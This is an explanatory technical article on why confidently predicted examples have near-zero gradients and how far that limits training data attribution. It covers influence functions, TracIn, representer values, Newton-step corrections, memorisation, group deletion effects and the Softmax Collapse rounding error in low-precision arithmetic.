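# Gradients of Confidently Predicted Examples and Their Reliability for Analysis

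## What the gradient of an example is and what analyses use it for

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The gradient of an example is the list of slopes of that example's loss, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Researchers also compare the gradients of two examples to estimate how learning from one would change the model's behaviour on the other. Methods for tracing an output to its training data, or for finding mislabelled and poisoned data, rely on such comparisons.

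An example is confidently predicted when the model gives the correct answer a probability close to 1. Its loss is then close to zero, and so is its gradient. This matters little for training, because the model has little left to learn from the example. It is more of a problem for analysis, because a tiny gradient may mean either that the example never mattered or that it mattered a great deal and the model has finished learning it.

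### From logits to the residual

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a score to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. An image classifier does the same with labels. These raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Write $t$ for the correct output and $p = q_t$ for its probability. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is then $L = -\log p$, with the natural logarithm. It is zero when $p = 1$ and grows without limit as $p$ falls towards zero. Putting the softmax formula into the loss gives $L = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_t$. Differentiating the first term with respect to $z_k$ gives $q_k$, and the second term subtracts 1 for the correct output only. So

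$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = q_k - y_k,$$

where the target $y_k$ is 1 for the correct output and 0 for every other. This difference, predicted probability minus target, is the residual. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give the same expression for targets that spread their probability over several outputs.

Suppose a model with a three-token vocabulary is continuing "The capital of France is", and gives "Paris" a logit of 6, "Lyon" 1 and "a" 0. The probabilities are 0.9909, 0.0067 and 0.0025. If "Paris" is correct, the residual is about −0.0091 for "Paris", +0.0067 for "Lyon" and +0.0025 for "a". A training step would slightly raise the logit for "Paris" and slightly lower the other two.

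The parameters sit behind the logits, and the chain rule connects the two:

$$\nabla_\theta L = J^\top (q - y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, and the Jacobian $J$ is a table of how strongly each logit responds to each parameter on this input. $J$ does not depend on the target, which affects the gradient only through the residual that multiplies $J$.

For the correct output the residual has size $1 - p$, and the entries for the wrong outputs add up to the same amount. The length of the whole residual is largest, at $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$, when a single wrong output holds all the leftover probability, and smallest, at slightly more than $1-p$, when the wrong outputs share it equally. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) carried both limits back through the layers of a network. They assumed that each layer scales a signal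 by a factor between two fixed positive limits, and concluded that the gradient at each layer's output lies between two multiples of $1-p$. Their objective comes from reinforcement learning and puts an extra weight on each token, but the argument also applies to cross-entropy.

The upper limit is secure, but the lower limit is less certain for language models because their last layer typically turns a few thousand internal values into scores for a hundred thousand tokens or more. Backpropagation through such a layer can map some nonzero residuals to zero. *ProFit* (2026) proves a lower limit for the full parameter gradient by assuming that the parameters can move the logits in every direction. In practice, the proportionality seems to hold reasonably well. When Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles, the measured gradient norms were roughly proportional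 to $1-p$.

Replacing cross-entropy with a similar loss does not remove the factor $1-p$. In *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study the losses $(1-p^\alpha)/\alpha$, which approach $-\log p$ as $\alpha$ goes to zero, and find that the slope on the correct logit is $-p^\alpha(1-p)$. Because the new factor $p^\alpha$ never exceeds 1, these losses give confident tokens more relative weight only by shrinking the gradients of unlikely ones.

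### The margin

Probabilities near 1 are hard to compare by eye, and the margin spreads them out. It is the log-odds of the correct output:

$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p} = z_t - \log\sum_{j \neq t} e^{z_j}$$

In terms of the margin $m$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ and the size of the residual is $e^{-m}/(1+e^{-m})$. When $m$ is above about 4, both are very nearly $e^{-m}$.

| Probability of the correct output | Loss | Size of the residual | Margin |
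|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 0.01 | 4.60 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

Between the last two rows, the margin doubles and the loss and the residual fall a hundredfold. The margin can keep growing as long as training pushes the logits apart. The residual never reaches zero in exact arithmetic, but standard software can round the correct output's share of it to exactly zero, an error called Softmax Collapse.

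### The tools that compare gradients

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given model output, called the query. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) divides the methods into those that retrain the model on different subsets of the data and those that compare the gradients of the training example and the query. The simplest retraining method removes one example, retrains the model and measures the change in the output, called the leave-one-out effect. Measuring this for $n$ examples takes $n$ training runs, which is why gradient methods are appealing.

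Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took the best-known gradient estimator from robust statistics. Give a training example $z$ slightly more weight, and the best-fitting parameters shift. The influence function estimates the effect of that shift on the loss of a query $z_q$:

$$I(z, z_q) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_q)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

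The rightmost factor in the formula is the gradient of the training example $z$. Multiplying it by the inverse of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, converts it into a parameter change, which is larger in directions where the loss surface is flat and smaller where it curves steeply. Multiplying by the query's gradient then gives the change in the query's loss. A negative score means that more weight on $z$ would lower that loss. Removing $z$ changes its weight by $-1/n$, so the predicted leave-one-out change is $-I/n$.

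The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached its single lowest point. Large networks satisfy neither condition, and their Hessian may have no inverse. The usual remedy is to approximate the Hessian and add a constant to its diagonal, called damping, so that the inversion is stable. The explainer *Influence functions* describes this remedy step by step.

For two-class logistic regression, a model with no hidden layers, the formula can be written out in full, with labels $y = \pm 1$ and inputs $x$:

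$$I(z, z_q) = -\,y_q\, y\,(1-p_q)(1-p)\; x_q^\top H^{-1} x$$

Both residuals appear as factors, so if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on both the training example and the query, their product is 0.0001. At 0.9999 on both, it is one hundred-millionth. When Koh and Liang removed the training example's factor for a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, many images whose influence should have been near zero received high scores, so the small factor is needed in this simple case. They also compared predicted influence with the effect of actual retraining on ten-digit classifiers and found a close match. That comparison covered only the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on a query the model had got wrong, so it is good evidence about large scores but provides little information about the small ones that confident predictions produce.

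TracIn does without the Hessian and follows the training run instead. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on example $z$ changes the query's loss by about $-\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients. Adding up these products over saved copies of the model, or checkpoints, gives

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_q) = \sum_{c} \eta_c\, \nabla_\theta L(z; \theta_c) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(z_q; \theta_c),$$

where $\eta_c$ is the learning rate at checkpoint $c$. The sign convention is the reverse of the one above: a positive score marks a training example that lowered the query's loss. Early checkpoints matter here, because they may date from a time when the model had not yet learned the example and its residual was still large. An analyst who kept only the final model has lost that information.

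Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two gradients $g$ and $g_q$ by their lengths:

$$\cos(g, g_q) = \frac{g \cdot g_q}{\lVert g\rVert\, \lVert g_q\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two gradients lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on their directions. Dividing each gradient by its length (unit normalization) and then taking the dot product gives the same number. A training example with $p = 0.9999$ therefore has the same weight as one with $p = 0.5$.

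In a language model, an example is usually a whole document, and its gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. A few surprising tokens can dominate that sum, so an attribution score for the document may mostly reflect a misspelt name or an unusual phrase.

Other analyses use the same quantities for different purposes. Data valuation estimates how much each example is worth, for instance by how well its gradient aligns with the gradient on a set of test questions. A curriculum orders or reweights examples during training, and may treat a large gradient as a sign that the model can still learn from an example. An audit ranks training examples by how closely their gradients match that of a known bad output, in the hope that the examples that caused it rank highest.

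### How many tokens are confident

Near-certain predictions are common enough for this to matter. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the model Qwen3-8B answer competition mathematics problems and recorded the entropy of its prediction at each of more than a million tokens. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and is zero for complete certainty. It was below 0.01 at 50.64% of the tokens. An entropy that low requires the top token to have a probability above about 0.998. Only a fifth of the tokens had an entropy above 0.672. The near-certain tokens tended to be word endings, fragments of code and pieces of mathematical expressions.

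The 50% figure comes from a model's own answers, which models predict more easily than other people's writing. *InfoSFT* (2026) measured average token probabilities between 0.905 and 0.936 for several Qwen and Llama models, again on mathematics and code that the models had written themselves. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the vast majority of tokens in two mathematics training sets also have very low entropy. On web documents, however, *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) reports widely scattered entropies for Llama-3.1-8B. A non-negligible number of contexts have entropy above 5, which is about as uncertain as a choice among 150 equally likely tokens. The 50% figure is best taken as typical of mathematical reasoning, and is probably too high for a general pretraining corpus.

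Many of the easy tokens in ordinary text are very common words. In *SuperBPE*, Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025) compared a standard tokenizer, which splits text into words and pieces of words, with one that also merges frequent phrases into single tokens. The merging removed many low-loss predictions, and they traced most of the difference to a small set of words such as "the", "of" and "to". Words inside fixed phrases are also easy to predict, such as "way" in "by the way", because few other words are likely to follow "by the".

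Models can predict other tokens well by copying. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, a 2026 paper, examines tokens that models predict well even though similar contexts are rare in the training data. In the cases it lists, the last few tokens had occurred earlier in the same text with the same continuation, so copying would have been enough. Across the whole group, the preceding two tokens had occurred earlier in the text 36% of the time, compared with 11% for other tokens. There may be no single training document behind such a prediction for an attribution method to find, because training gave the model a general ability to copy, and a great many documents must have contributed to it.

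Tokens seem to reach this state fairly abruptly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss of individual tokens through training and found that it typically stays flat, drops over a short interval, and then levels off at a lower value. If the loss levels off near zero, all of the token's informative gradients occur during the drop. After that the token is in saturation, meaning the model predicts it so well that its loss gradient stays near zero throughout the period under analysis.

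Small gradients can still add up. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) found that, in reinforcement learning updates, tokens with a probability above 0.8 together gave a gradient half as long as the full gradient. Tokens below 0.2 gave one about four times as long as the full gradient, which is possible because the contributions of different groups partly cancel. However, residuals vary widely among tokens above 0.8. A token at 0.81 has a residual almost a hundred times that of a token at 0.998, so the less certain tokens may account for much of the group's gradient.

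### Three questions of reliability

Whether an analyst can trust such gradients depends on three things that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the computer returned the gradient that the formula defines. The residual of a very confident prediction is the difference between 1 and a number almost equal to 1, and a format with few digits may lose it to rounding. This kind of error is a bug that better code can fix.

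Even if a gradient is computed accurately, its direction may not carry information. In the Paris example, dividing the residual by $1-p$ leaves −1 for "Paris", 0.73 for "Lyon" and 0.27 for "a". These figures would be the same if the model were a thousand times more certain, provided "Lyon" and "a" kept their relative odds. The direction of a confident example's gradient therefore depends on the relative probabilities of the other tokens, as well as on the Jacobian. Those relative probabilities could reflect real knowledge, such as that Lyon is a French city, or arbitrary differences between tokens the model has almost ruled out. Training on examples with similar gradients and checking whether the model's output on the query changes as predicted might distinguish the two, but greater numerical precision would not.

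The size of a gradient measures how much the loss would change if the parameters moved slightly from their current values. Someone tracing a fact to its source wants to know which examples taught it to the model, possibly much earlier in training. If a document taught the model the fact early on and the model has predicted it with probability 0.9999 ever since, the document's final gradient is tiny. That gradient correctly reflects how little the loss would change now, but it is misleading about where the model learned the fact. A token's own gradient also doesn't show how far its probability will move in training. When Yang and colleagues updated their model only on tokens with probabilities below 0.25, the probabilities of confidently predicted tokens changed more than when they updated it on those confident tokens.

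*Influence functions* describes a small experiment with a network trained on handwritten digits. The experiment looked up the most influential training images for several queries. For some queries, every training image in the sample had an influence of about zero. The post doesn't give a cause. Confident predictions on those queries would produce this result, because the query's residual multiplies every score. So would a rounding error, or a sample that happened to miss the relevant images. Recomputing the scores in higher precision would reveal a rounding error, and a larger sample would test the last explanation. Even if the zeros remained after both checks, they would not show that the training images had no effect, because the network must have learned to read those digits from some of them.

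## What a near-zero gradient says about an example's effect on the model

When an example's gradient is near zero, one more small training step on it would barely change the model. The model might still be very different if it had never seen the example, and a model small enough to solve by hand shows how large that difference can be.

### Deleting the only training example

Take a model with one parameter $w$, one training example and a little weight decay, which is a penalty that keeps parameters small. Let the example's margin be $w$ itself. Training then minimises

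$$\log(1+e^{-w}) + 0.0005\,w^2$$

The first term falls as $w$ grows and the second rises. Their slopes cancel where $1-p = 0.001\,w$, which gives $w = 5.245$. At that point the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9948, the loss is 0.0053, and the loss gradient has size 0.0052.

Retraining without the example leaves only the weight decay, so $w$ goes to 0, the probability drops to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.693. The example was the only reason for the model's prediction, even though its gradient was close to zero. Its gradient was small because a magnitude of 0.0052 is enough to balance the weak weight decay at $w = 5.245$.

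The influence function divides the gradient by the curvature at the solution, which is $p(1-p) + 0.001 = 0.0062$, and predicts that deleting the example will lower its margin by 0.84. Deletion actually lowers the margin by 5.245. Because the query here is the example itself, the predicted rise in loss is 0.84 times the same gradient, or 0.0044. The true rise is 0.688, about 155 times as much.

That factor is the product of two errors. The influence function predicts a change in the margin that is 6.2 times too small, and converting the margin change into a change in loss introduces a further factor of 25. The conversion uses the slope of the loss at $w = 5.245$, where the loss is nearly flat, but the loss gets much steeper as $w$ falls. Even the correct margin change would give a predicted rise in loss of only 0.0275. An analyst can avoid this second error by predicting the change in the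 margin instead of the loss.

The first error comes from the curvature. The example itself contributes 0.0052 of the 0.0062, and removing the example removes that part. A Newton step, which moves to the lowest point of a parabola fitted to the remaining loss, uses only the other 0.001. It predicts a margin change of $0.005245/0.001 = 5.245$, which is exact because the remaining loss is a parabola.

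Damping makes the estimate worse. A damping constant of 0.01 is larger than all the curvature in this problem, and it lowers the predicted margin change from 0.84 to 0.32. The problem becomes more severe if the weight decay is a thousand times weaker:

| Curvature of the weight decay | Gradient size | True margin change | Influence function | Influence function with damping of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
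| 0.001 | 0.0052 | 5.245 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000011 | 11.38 | 0.92 | 0.001 |

Between the two rows, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 460, while the effect of deleting the example more than doubles. The undamped influence function cannot reproduce this growth, because its prediction is $w/(1+pw)$, which never exceeds 1 in this model. With damping, the prediction shrinks along with the gradient.

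### The Newton step for logistic regression

The same correction has a closed form for logistic regression with many examples. Let example $i$ have input $x_i$, label $y_i = \pm 1$ and correct-label probability $p_i$, and let weight decay contribute a curvature of $\lambda$. The curvature of the whole training loss, summed over examples, is

$$A = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,x_j x_j^\top + \lambda I$$

The Newton step then predicts that deleting example $i$ lowers the margin of a query $x_q$ by

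$$\Delta m_q \approx \frac{y_q\,y_i\,(1-p_i)\;x_q^\top A^{-1}x_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad h_i = p_i(1-p_i)\;x_i^\top A^{-1}x_i$$

The numerator is the influence function's prediction. The denominator removes example $i$'s own curvature from $A$. $h_i$, called the leverage, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the curvature in the example's direction comes from the example itself. If many other examples have similar inputs, the leverage is close to 0 and the correction hardly matters. In the one-example model the leverage is 0.84, so the denominator is 0.16 and the prediction grows by the missing factor of 6.2.

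A confident example can have high leverage even though $p_i(1-p_i)$ is tiny, because $A^{-1}$ can be huge in a direction that no other example covers. Call an example isolated if its input is orthogonal to every other input. For an isolated example at the minimum of the regularised loss, the correction factor $1/(1-h_i)$ equals $1 + p_i m_i$, where $m_i$ is the example's margin. This is about 10 when $p_i = 0.9999$. So for isolated examples, the influence function becomes less accurate as the model becomes more confident.

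Leverages can't all be high when the data greatly outnumber the parameters, because they add up to no more than the number of parameters. With 100 parameters and 10,000 examples, the average is at most 0.01. This limit doesn't keep leverages low in a model with more parameters than examples. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) multiplied each example's influence by $1/(1-h_i)$ and compared the results with retraining on five image, text and audio datasets. The corrected scores closely matched the true effects, while the ordinary ones usually underestimated them, especially when regularisation was weak or the parameters were numerous relative to the data. In one test, they added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training set. The ordinary influence function tended to underestimate how much removing the copy would change the prediction on that image, which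 is a worrying problem for anyone looking for poisoned data.

In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) later analysed how the errors in estimating the effect of deleting a single example scale, for logistic regression on $n$ examples with $d$ random Gaussian features. Up to logarithmic factors, the Newton step's average error in the parameters is $d/n^2$ and the influence function's is $d^{3/2}/n^2$, so the Newton step is more accurate by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. Both errors are small in this setting, since the proof assumes that $d$ is much less than $\sqrt{n}$. The proof doesn't cover an isolated example in a large network.

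Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) built *TRAK*, an attribution method for neural networks, on this Newton formula, with projected gradients in place of the inputs. They left out the denominator and the weights $p_j(1-p_j)$ inside $A$ because both had little effect on their estimates. That is believable for typical examples in the image and text classifiers they tested. Their main benchmark measures how well the scores rank the outputs of models trained on random halves of the data, averaged over 2,000 test examples. Thousands of training examples contribute to each output, so a large error on one isolated example would barely change the ranking.

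Leaving out the denominator and the weights could cause a large error for an isolated memorised example. In the one-example model, the formula without them predicts a margin change of $1-p$, or 0.0052, which is a thousand times too small. TRAK may avoid some of this error by averaging $1-p$ over models trained on different random subsets. Some of those models were not trained on the example and assign it a lower $p$, which raises the average. An analyst who applies the simplified formula to a single final model doesn't get this benefit.

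### When small gradients do mean small contributions

There are settings in which the size of the final gradient is a good guide to what an example contributes. One is a network whose last layer has weight decay and has reached a point where the total gradient is zero. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the last layer's weights are then a weighted sum of the training examples' features, the values that feed into that layer. With $f_i$ for the features of example $i$ and a penalty of $\lambda_1$ times the squared weights, the logits of a query are

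$$z(x_q) = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\, f_i^\top f_q, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda_1 n}\,(q_i - y_i)$$

Here $q_i - y_i$ is the residual of training example $i$. Each term of the sum, called a representer value, is that residual times the similarity between the training example's features and those of the example being predicted. The terms add up to the prediction. If two training examples have the same features and one has a residual a hundred times smaller, that one contributes a hundred times less.

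This supports comparing gradients with one another, but a small gradient can still make a large contribution. In the one-example model, the representer value is $0.005245/0.001 = 5.245$, the entire margin, because the formula divides the small residual by a weight-decay term that is also small. The researchers' test also relied on relative size. They flipped 40% of the labels in a two-class image dataset, trained a logistic regression on it and checked the examples with the largest weights first. This found about as many wrong labels as influence functions did, and the corrected data gave better test accuracy.

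The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that representer values depend only on the final layer's representation, so they leave out an example's effect on the earlier layers. To explain a network trained without the right penalty, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer to reproduce the network's own predictions. The residual in the formula is then the gap between the refitted and original predictions, instead of $1-p$ for the true label.

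A second argument for trusting small gradients comes from training without weight decay. If a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, the logistic loss has no minimum, because scaling up the separating weights always lowers it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that in this case gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to the maximum-margin separator. This is the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples, which are called support vectors.

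The residual shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$, so an example with a margin of 10 has a residual about 22,000 times larger than one with a margin of 20. Doubling the weights squares that ratio. Late in training, almost all of the remaining gradient therefore comes from the support vectors, which alone determine the final direction of the weights. In this setting, an example whose gradient is tiny compared with the others can be deleted without changing that direction.

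However, the support vectors' gradients also go to zero, so an analyst who discarded every example whose gradient fell below a fixed threshold would eventually discard all of them. The theorem describes a limit that training approaches very slowly. The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps, but the distance from the limiting direction typically falls only as $1/\log t$, so examples with large margins can still affect a classifier whose training stops earlier. The proof is specific to gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues warn that Adam, an optimiser with adaptive step sizes, tends to reach different solutions. *Position* (2026) describes a later extension to deep networks whose output scales with a fixed power of their weights, and reports that margins on two image datasets grew during training as the theory predicts. But those networks also learn their features from the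 data, so deleting an example could change the features of all the others.

### Memorised examples

Retraining experiments provide the most direct evidence against the inference from small gradient to small effect. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, defined the memorisation of a training example as a difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

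The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. A score near 1 means that models get the example right only if they trained on it. To estimate the scores, Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Each model trained on a random 70% of the data, so every example was present for some models and absent for others. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that such an estimate describes the training procedure as a whole, not any particular model.

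About 32% of the ImageNet training examples scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The random group probably contained many easy images whose removal had little effect on accuracy. In CIFAR-100, some memorised training images strongly affected individual test images. Removing those training images lowered accuracy on the affected test images from 72% to 45%. Most of these test images depended strongly on a single training image.

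The experiments recorded whether the model predicted the right label but not the probability it gave that label, so they don't show how many of the memorised examples had near-zero gradients. A large share probably did, because standard training usually gets 95–100% of training labels right, and cross-entropy continues to raise the probability of a correct label after the model has learned it. A model can then be confident about a memorised image solely because it trained on that image, as in the one-example model.

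Feldman and Zhang also ran a version of the experiment that needed less compute. They trained a single network on all the CIFAR-100 data, kept its internal features, and retrained only the last layer on the random subsets. Only 38 examples had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. The memorisation had already happened in the earlier layers, which placed each memorised image close to others with the same label. This is a serious problem for any analysis that uses only last-layer gradients, including representer values, because the last layer can easily fit such an example and its gradient doesn't show how much the earlier layers had to learn.

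### Examples that matter only as a group

Sometimes a small gradient correctly predicts that deleting one example will change little, but the example belongs to a group that matters a great deal. *Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020) gives the simplest case: for many models, removing one of two duplicates has no effect, and removing both changes the model significantly. The one-parameter model shows the same pattern when it trains on several identical copies of its example, with the weight decay unchanged:

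| Copies | Gradient size of each copy | Leverage of each copy | Margin lost by deleting one | Margin lost by deleting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0052 | 0.84 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 0.0029 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 5.83 |
| 10 | 0.0007 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 7.23 |

With ten copies, the separate effects of deleting each one add up to less than 1, but deleting all ten together has an effect of 7.23. The gradients keep some information, since the single example's gradient is about seven times larger than that of any one copy, but deleting the single example has more than fifty times the effect of deleting one copy. Leverage better separates the two cases by how much support an example has from others.

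The Newton step is also inaccurate when one of two copies is deleted. It predicts that the margin will fall by 0.75, but it actually falls by 0.59. As the margin falls, the model becomes less certain about the remaining copy, and that copy's curvature rises. The Newton step uses the curvature from before the deletion, so it overestimates the drop. It is exact again when both copies are deleted, because only the weight decay remains.

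In linear regression the group effect has an exact formula. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, showed that deleting all $c$ copies of an example with leverage $h$ has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of deleting one. For ten copies with a leverage of 0.09 each, the ratio is 91. It grows without limit as $ch$ approaches 1. The same paper gives cases in which two influential examples partly cancel, so that deleting both has less effect than deleting only one. A list of individual scores, even perfectly accurate ones, can therefore fail to identify the group that matters most.

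Summed influence scores seem to do better on real datasets than on these constructions. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, built 1,700 groups in each of five datasets, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They chose many groups to be hard cases, such as clusters of similar examples, and retrained logistic regression models without each group. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, although the predictions were usually too small. Summed influence scores can therefore work well for ranking large groups in simple models.

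Koh and colleagues could not explain why the correlation was so high, and showed with artificial data that it is not guaranteed. Rubinstein and Hopkins offer a plausible explanation in *Rescaled Influence Functions*. If most examples have similar leverage, the influence function underestimates their effects by a similar factor, which preserves their order. The order was not preserved in their comparison of cat and dog images, where different ways of choosing the groups gave different factors. Such differences are most likely for isolated examples and tight clusters.

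Redundancy also causes trouble when an analyst chooses training data by individual scores. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) selected subsets from a pool of 5,000 images and trained a small network from scratch on each. Subsets chosen by ordinary influence gave a higher test loss than random ones. The smaller influence-chosen subsets came from only a few classes because similar images had similarly high scores, and each extra similar image contributed little. A term that penalised redundant choices restored the variety of classes.

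### What influence functions estimate in a neural network

The comparisons so far judge the influence function by how well it predicts the result of retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that in neural networks it instead estimates how the trained model would respond to being pushed to do worse on one example while its predictions on the training data stayed as close as possible to what they are now.

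They call this the proximal Bregman response. Write $\theta^s$ for the trained parameters, $z$ for the example to remove and $\delta$ for the damping constant. The response is the set of parameters that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta,\theta^s)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}L(z;\theta)\;+\;\frac{\delta}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

The term $D_i$, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the prediction on training example $i$ has moved. With cross-entropy, minimising it amounts to training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the original labels. The middle term favours a higher loss on $z$, to simulate removing $z$. The last term is the damping term, which penalises any movement away from the current parameters.

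Bae and colleagues divide the gap between influence functions and retraining into five parts. Three arise because the two methods measure different things. Retraining usually starts from random parameters, while influence functions describe a change that starts from the trained model. Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones. If training stopped early, retraining for longer also improves the fit to all the other examples, regardless of the deletion. The other two parts are approximation errors, one from treating the response as linear and one from inverting the curvature matrix only roughly. In their experiments, the first three parts accounted for most of the gap.

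The one-example model shows how much the starting point can matter. Suppose the analyst deletes the example and trains the existing model for another 1,000 steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. Only the weak weight decay moves $w$, so the margin falls from 5.245 to about 4.75 and the model still gives the label a probability of 0.991. Training from scratch at $w = 0$ without the example would leave that probability at 0.5. Stopping after a limited number of steps works much like damping. When the penalty on movement includes the weight decay, the proximal Bregman response with a damping of 0.01 lowers the margin by 0.48, close to the 0.50 lost in those 1,000 steps.

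For networks trained on handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates of the change in test loss with three alternatives. The table gives the Pearson correlation for two of the networks, where 1 is perfect linear agreement:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
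| ResNet-20, a deeper image network | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

These figures come from deleting 20 randomly chosen examples, one at a time. Deleting one random example out of thousands usually has a small effect that chance differences between training runs can hide, so the exact correlations with retraining mean little. The agreement with the proximal Bregman response is much more consistent, although rank agreement was only 0.52 for one of the five networks.

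This interpretation has become standard. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted it when applying the method to language models, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a way around the original formulation's poor performance. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped calculation as exact for this different quantity. Strictly, the calculation gives the exact initial rate at which the response changes as the example loses weight, and the full response to deletion can be larger.

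The proximal Bregman response explains why confidently predicted examples can have very small scores even when the code is correct. The push away from the current model is proportional to an example's residual, which is small here, and it is further limited by damping and by the penalty for changing the model's other predictions. A near-zero score may therefore mean only that nearby models behave alike on the query.

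The small approximation errors that Bae and colleagues found may not carry over to isolated examples, because they deleted examples at random and most random examples have many similar neighbours. In the one-example model with a damping of 0.01, the influence function predicts a margin change of 0.32, while the proximal Bregman response gives 0.48. The prediction is a third too low even on this easier question because the influence function still includes the deleted example's own curvature.

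## Rounding errors in the gradients of confident predictions

A near-zero influence score can also come from rounding error. Standard software can round part of a confident prediction's residual to zero, and the gradient it returns then has the wrong direction and size.

### Absorption and underflow

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. It has a fixed number of significant binary digits, or bits, which determine its precision, and an exponent that scales them. The range of the exponent determines how large or small a number the format can hold. Because the exponent adjusts to the number's size, 0.00000001234 keeps as many significant digits as 1.234.

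Small numbers can still be lost in two ways. Absorption happens when a computer adds a small number to a much larger one and the result has no room for the small number's digits. In bf16, a 16-bit format common in language model training, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, so 1 + 0.003 gives exactly 1, even though bf16 can store 0.003 by itself. Underflow happens when a number is too small for the format's range of exponents and becomes zero, even without addition.

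### Softmax Collapse

Exponentials of large logits overflow, so standard software subtracts the largest logit from all of them before computing the softmax. This leaves the probabilities unchanged in exact arithmetic. If the model is confident and correct, the largest logit belongs to the correct output, and the calculation goes as follows:

1. The shifted logit of the correct output is 0, so its exponential is 1.
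2. The exponentials of all the other outputs add up to $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin.
3. The software adds these to get the softmax denominator, $1+e^{-m}$. If $e^{-m}$ is small enough, absorption makes the sum exactly 1.
4. The probability of the correct output is then $1/1 = 1$, its loss is $\log 1 = 0$, and its residual is $1 - 1 = 0$.
5. The gradient for each wrong output $j$ is $e^{z_j - z_t}$ divided by the denominator. The software never adds 1 to this numerator, so the gradient survives.

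Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, derives the margin at which this happens. In a format with $b$ significant bits, the next number after 1 is $1+2^{1-b}$. Computers normally round to the nearest number they can represent, so an addition smaller than half that gap disappears. Collapse therefore begins when $e^{-m} < 2^{-b}$, or

$$m > b \ln 2$$

The formula matches the thresholds that Barron and colleagues found in their experiments. Two other papers put the fp32 threshold slightly lower, at about 16, because they use the whole gap instead of half of it. These are *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025), which named the error, and *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026).

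| Format | Significant bits | Margin at which collapse begins | Probability at that margin | Smallest number at full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 5.5 | 0.996 | about 10⁻³⁸ |
| fp16 | 11 | 7.6 | 0.9995 | 0.00006 |
| fp32 | 24 | 16.6 | 0.99999994 | about 10⁻³⁸ |
| fp64 | 53 | 36.7 | 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ | about 10⁻³⁰⁸ |

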